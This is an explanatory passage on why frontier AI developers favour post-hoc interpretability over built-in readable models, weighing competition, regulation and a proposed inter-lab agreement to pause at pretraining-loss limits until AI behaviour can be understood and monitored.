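Frontier developers' publications suggest that they expect to keep training standard models and explain them afterwards. Anthropic has focused on decomposition and used it in audits before release. OpenAI built the weight-sparse models but treats them as a scientific tool. Gao and colleagues hope to build a series of them, up to the ability of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and look for circuit patterns that also occur in frontier models.

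Competition explains much of this. A laboratory that needs a third more compute to reach the same loss will fall behind its rivals unless customers pay for the explanations. Banks and hospitals might, because they have to justify their decisions. A publisher's copyright claim would also give a developer a reason to want a model whose outputs are easier to trace to training data. But a bank can often satisfy its regulator with a small model, and the EU's rules on high-risk systems do not prescribe any type of model. The law would create a stronger incentive if it required a test, such as changing the stated factors, to show that the reasons given to a person determined the outcome.

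An agreement among the laboratories could also change the incentives. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. According to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

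Under such an agreement, a less efficient design would be less of a disadvantage, because every laboratory would stop at the same loss. A laboratory with a more readable model might also reach the required level of understanding first. The agreement would favour built-in concepts only if the milestone required evidence that post-hoc methods could not supply more easily. It would also have to cover reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure and which may change what the concepts mean.
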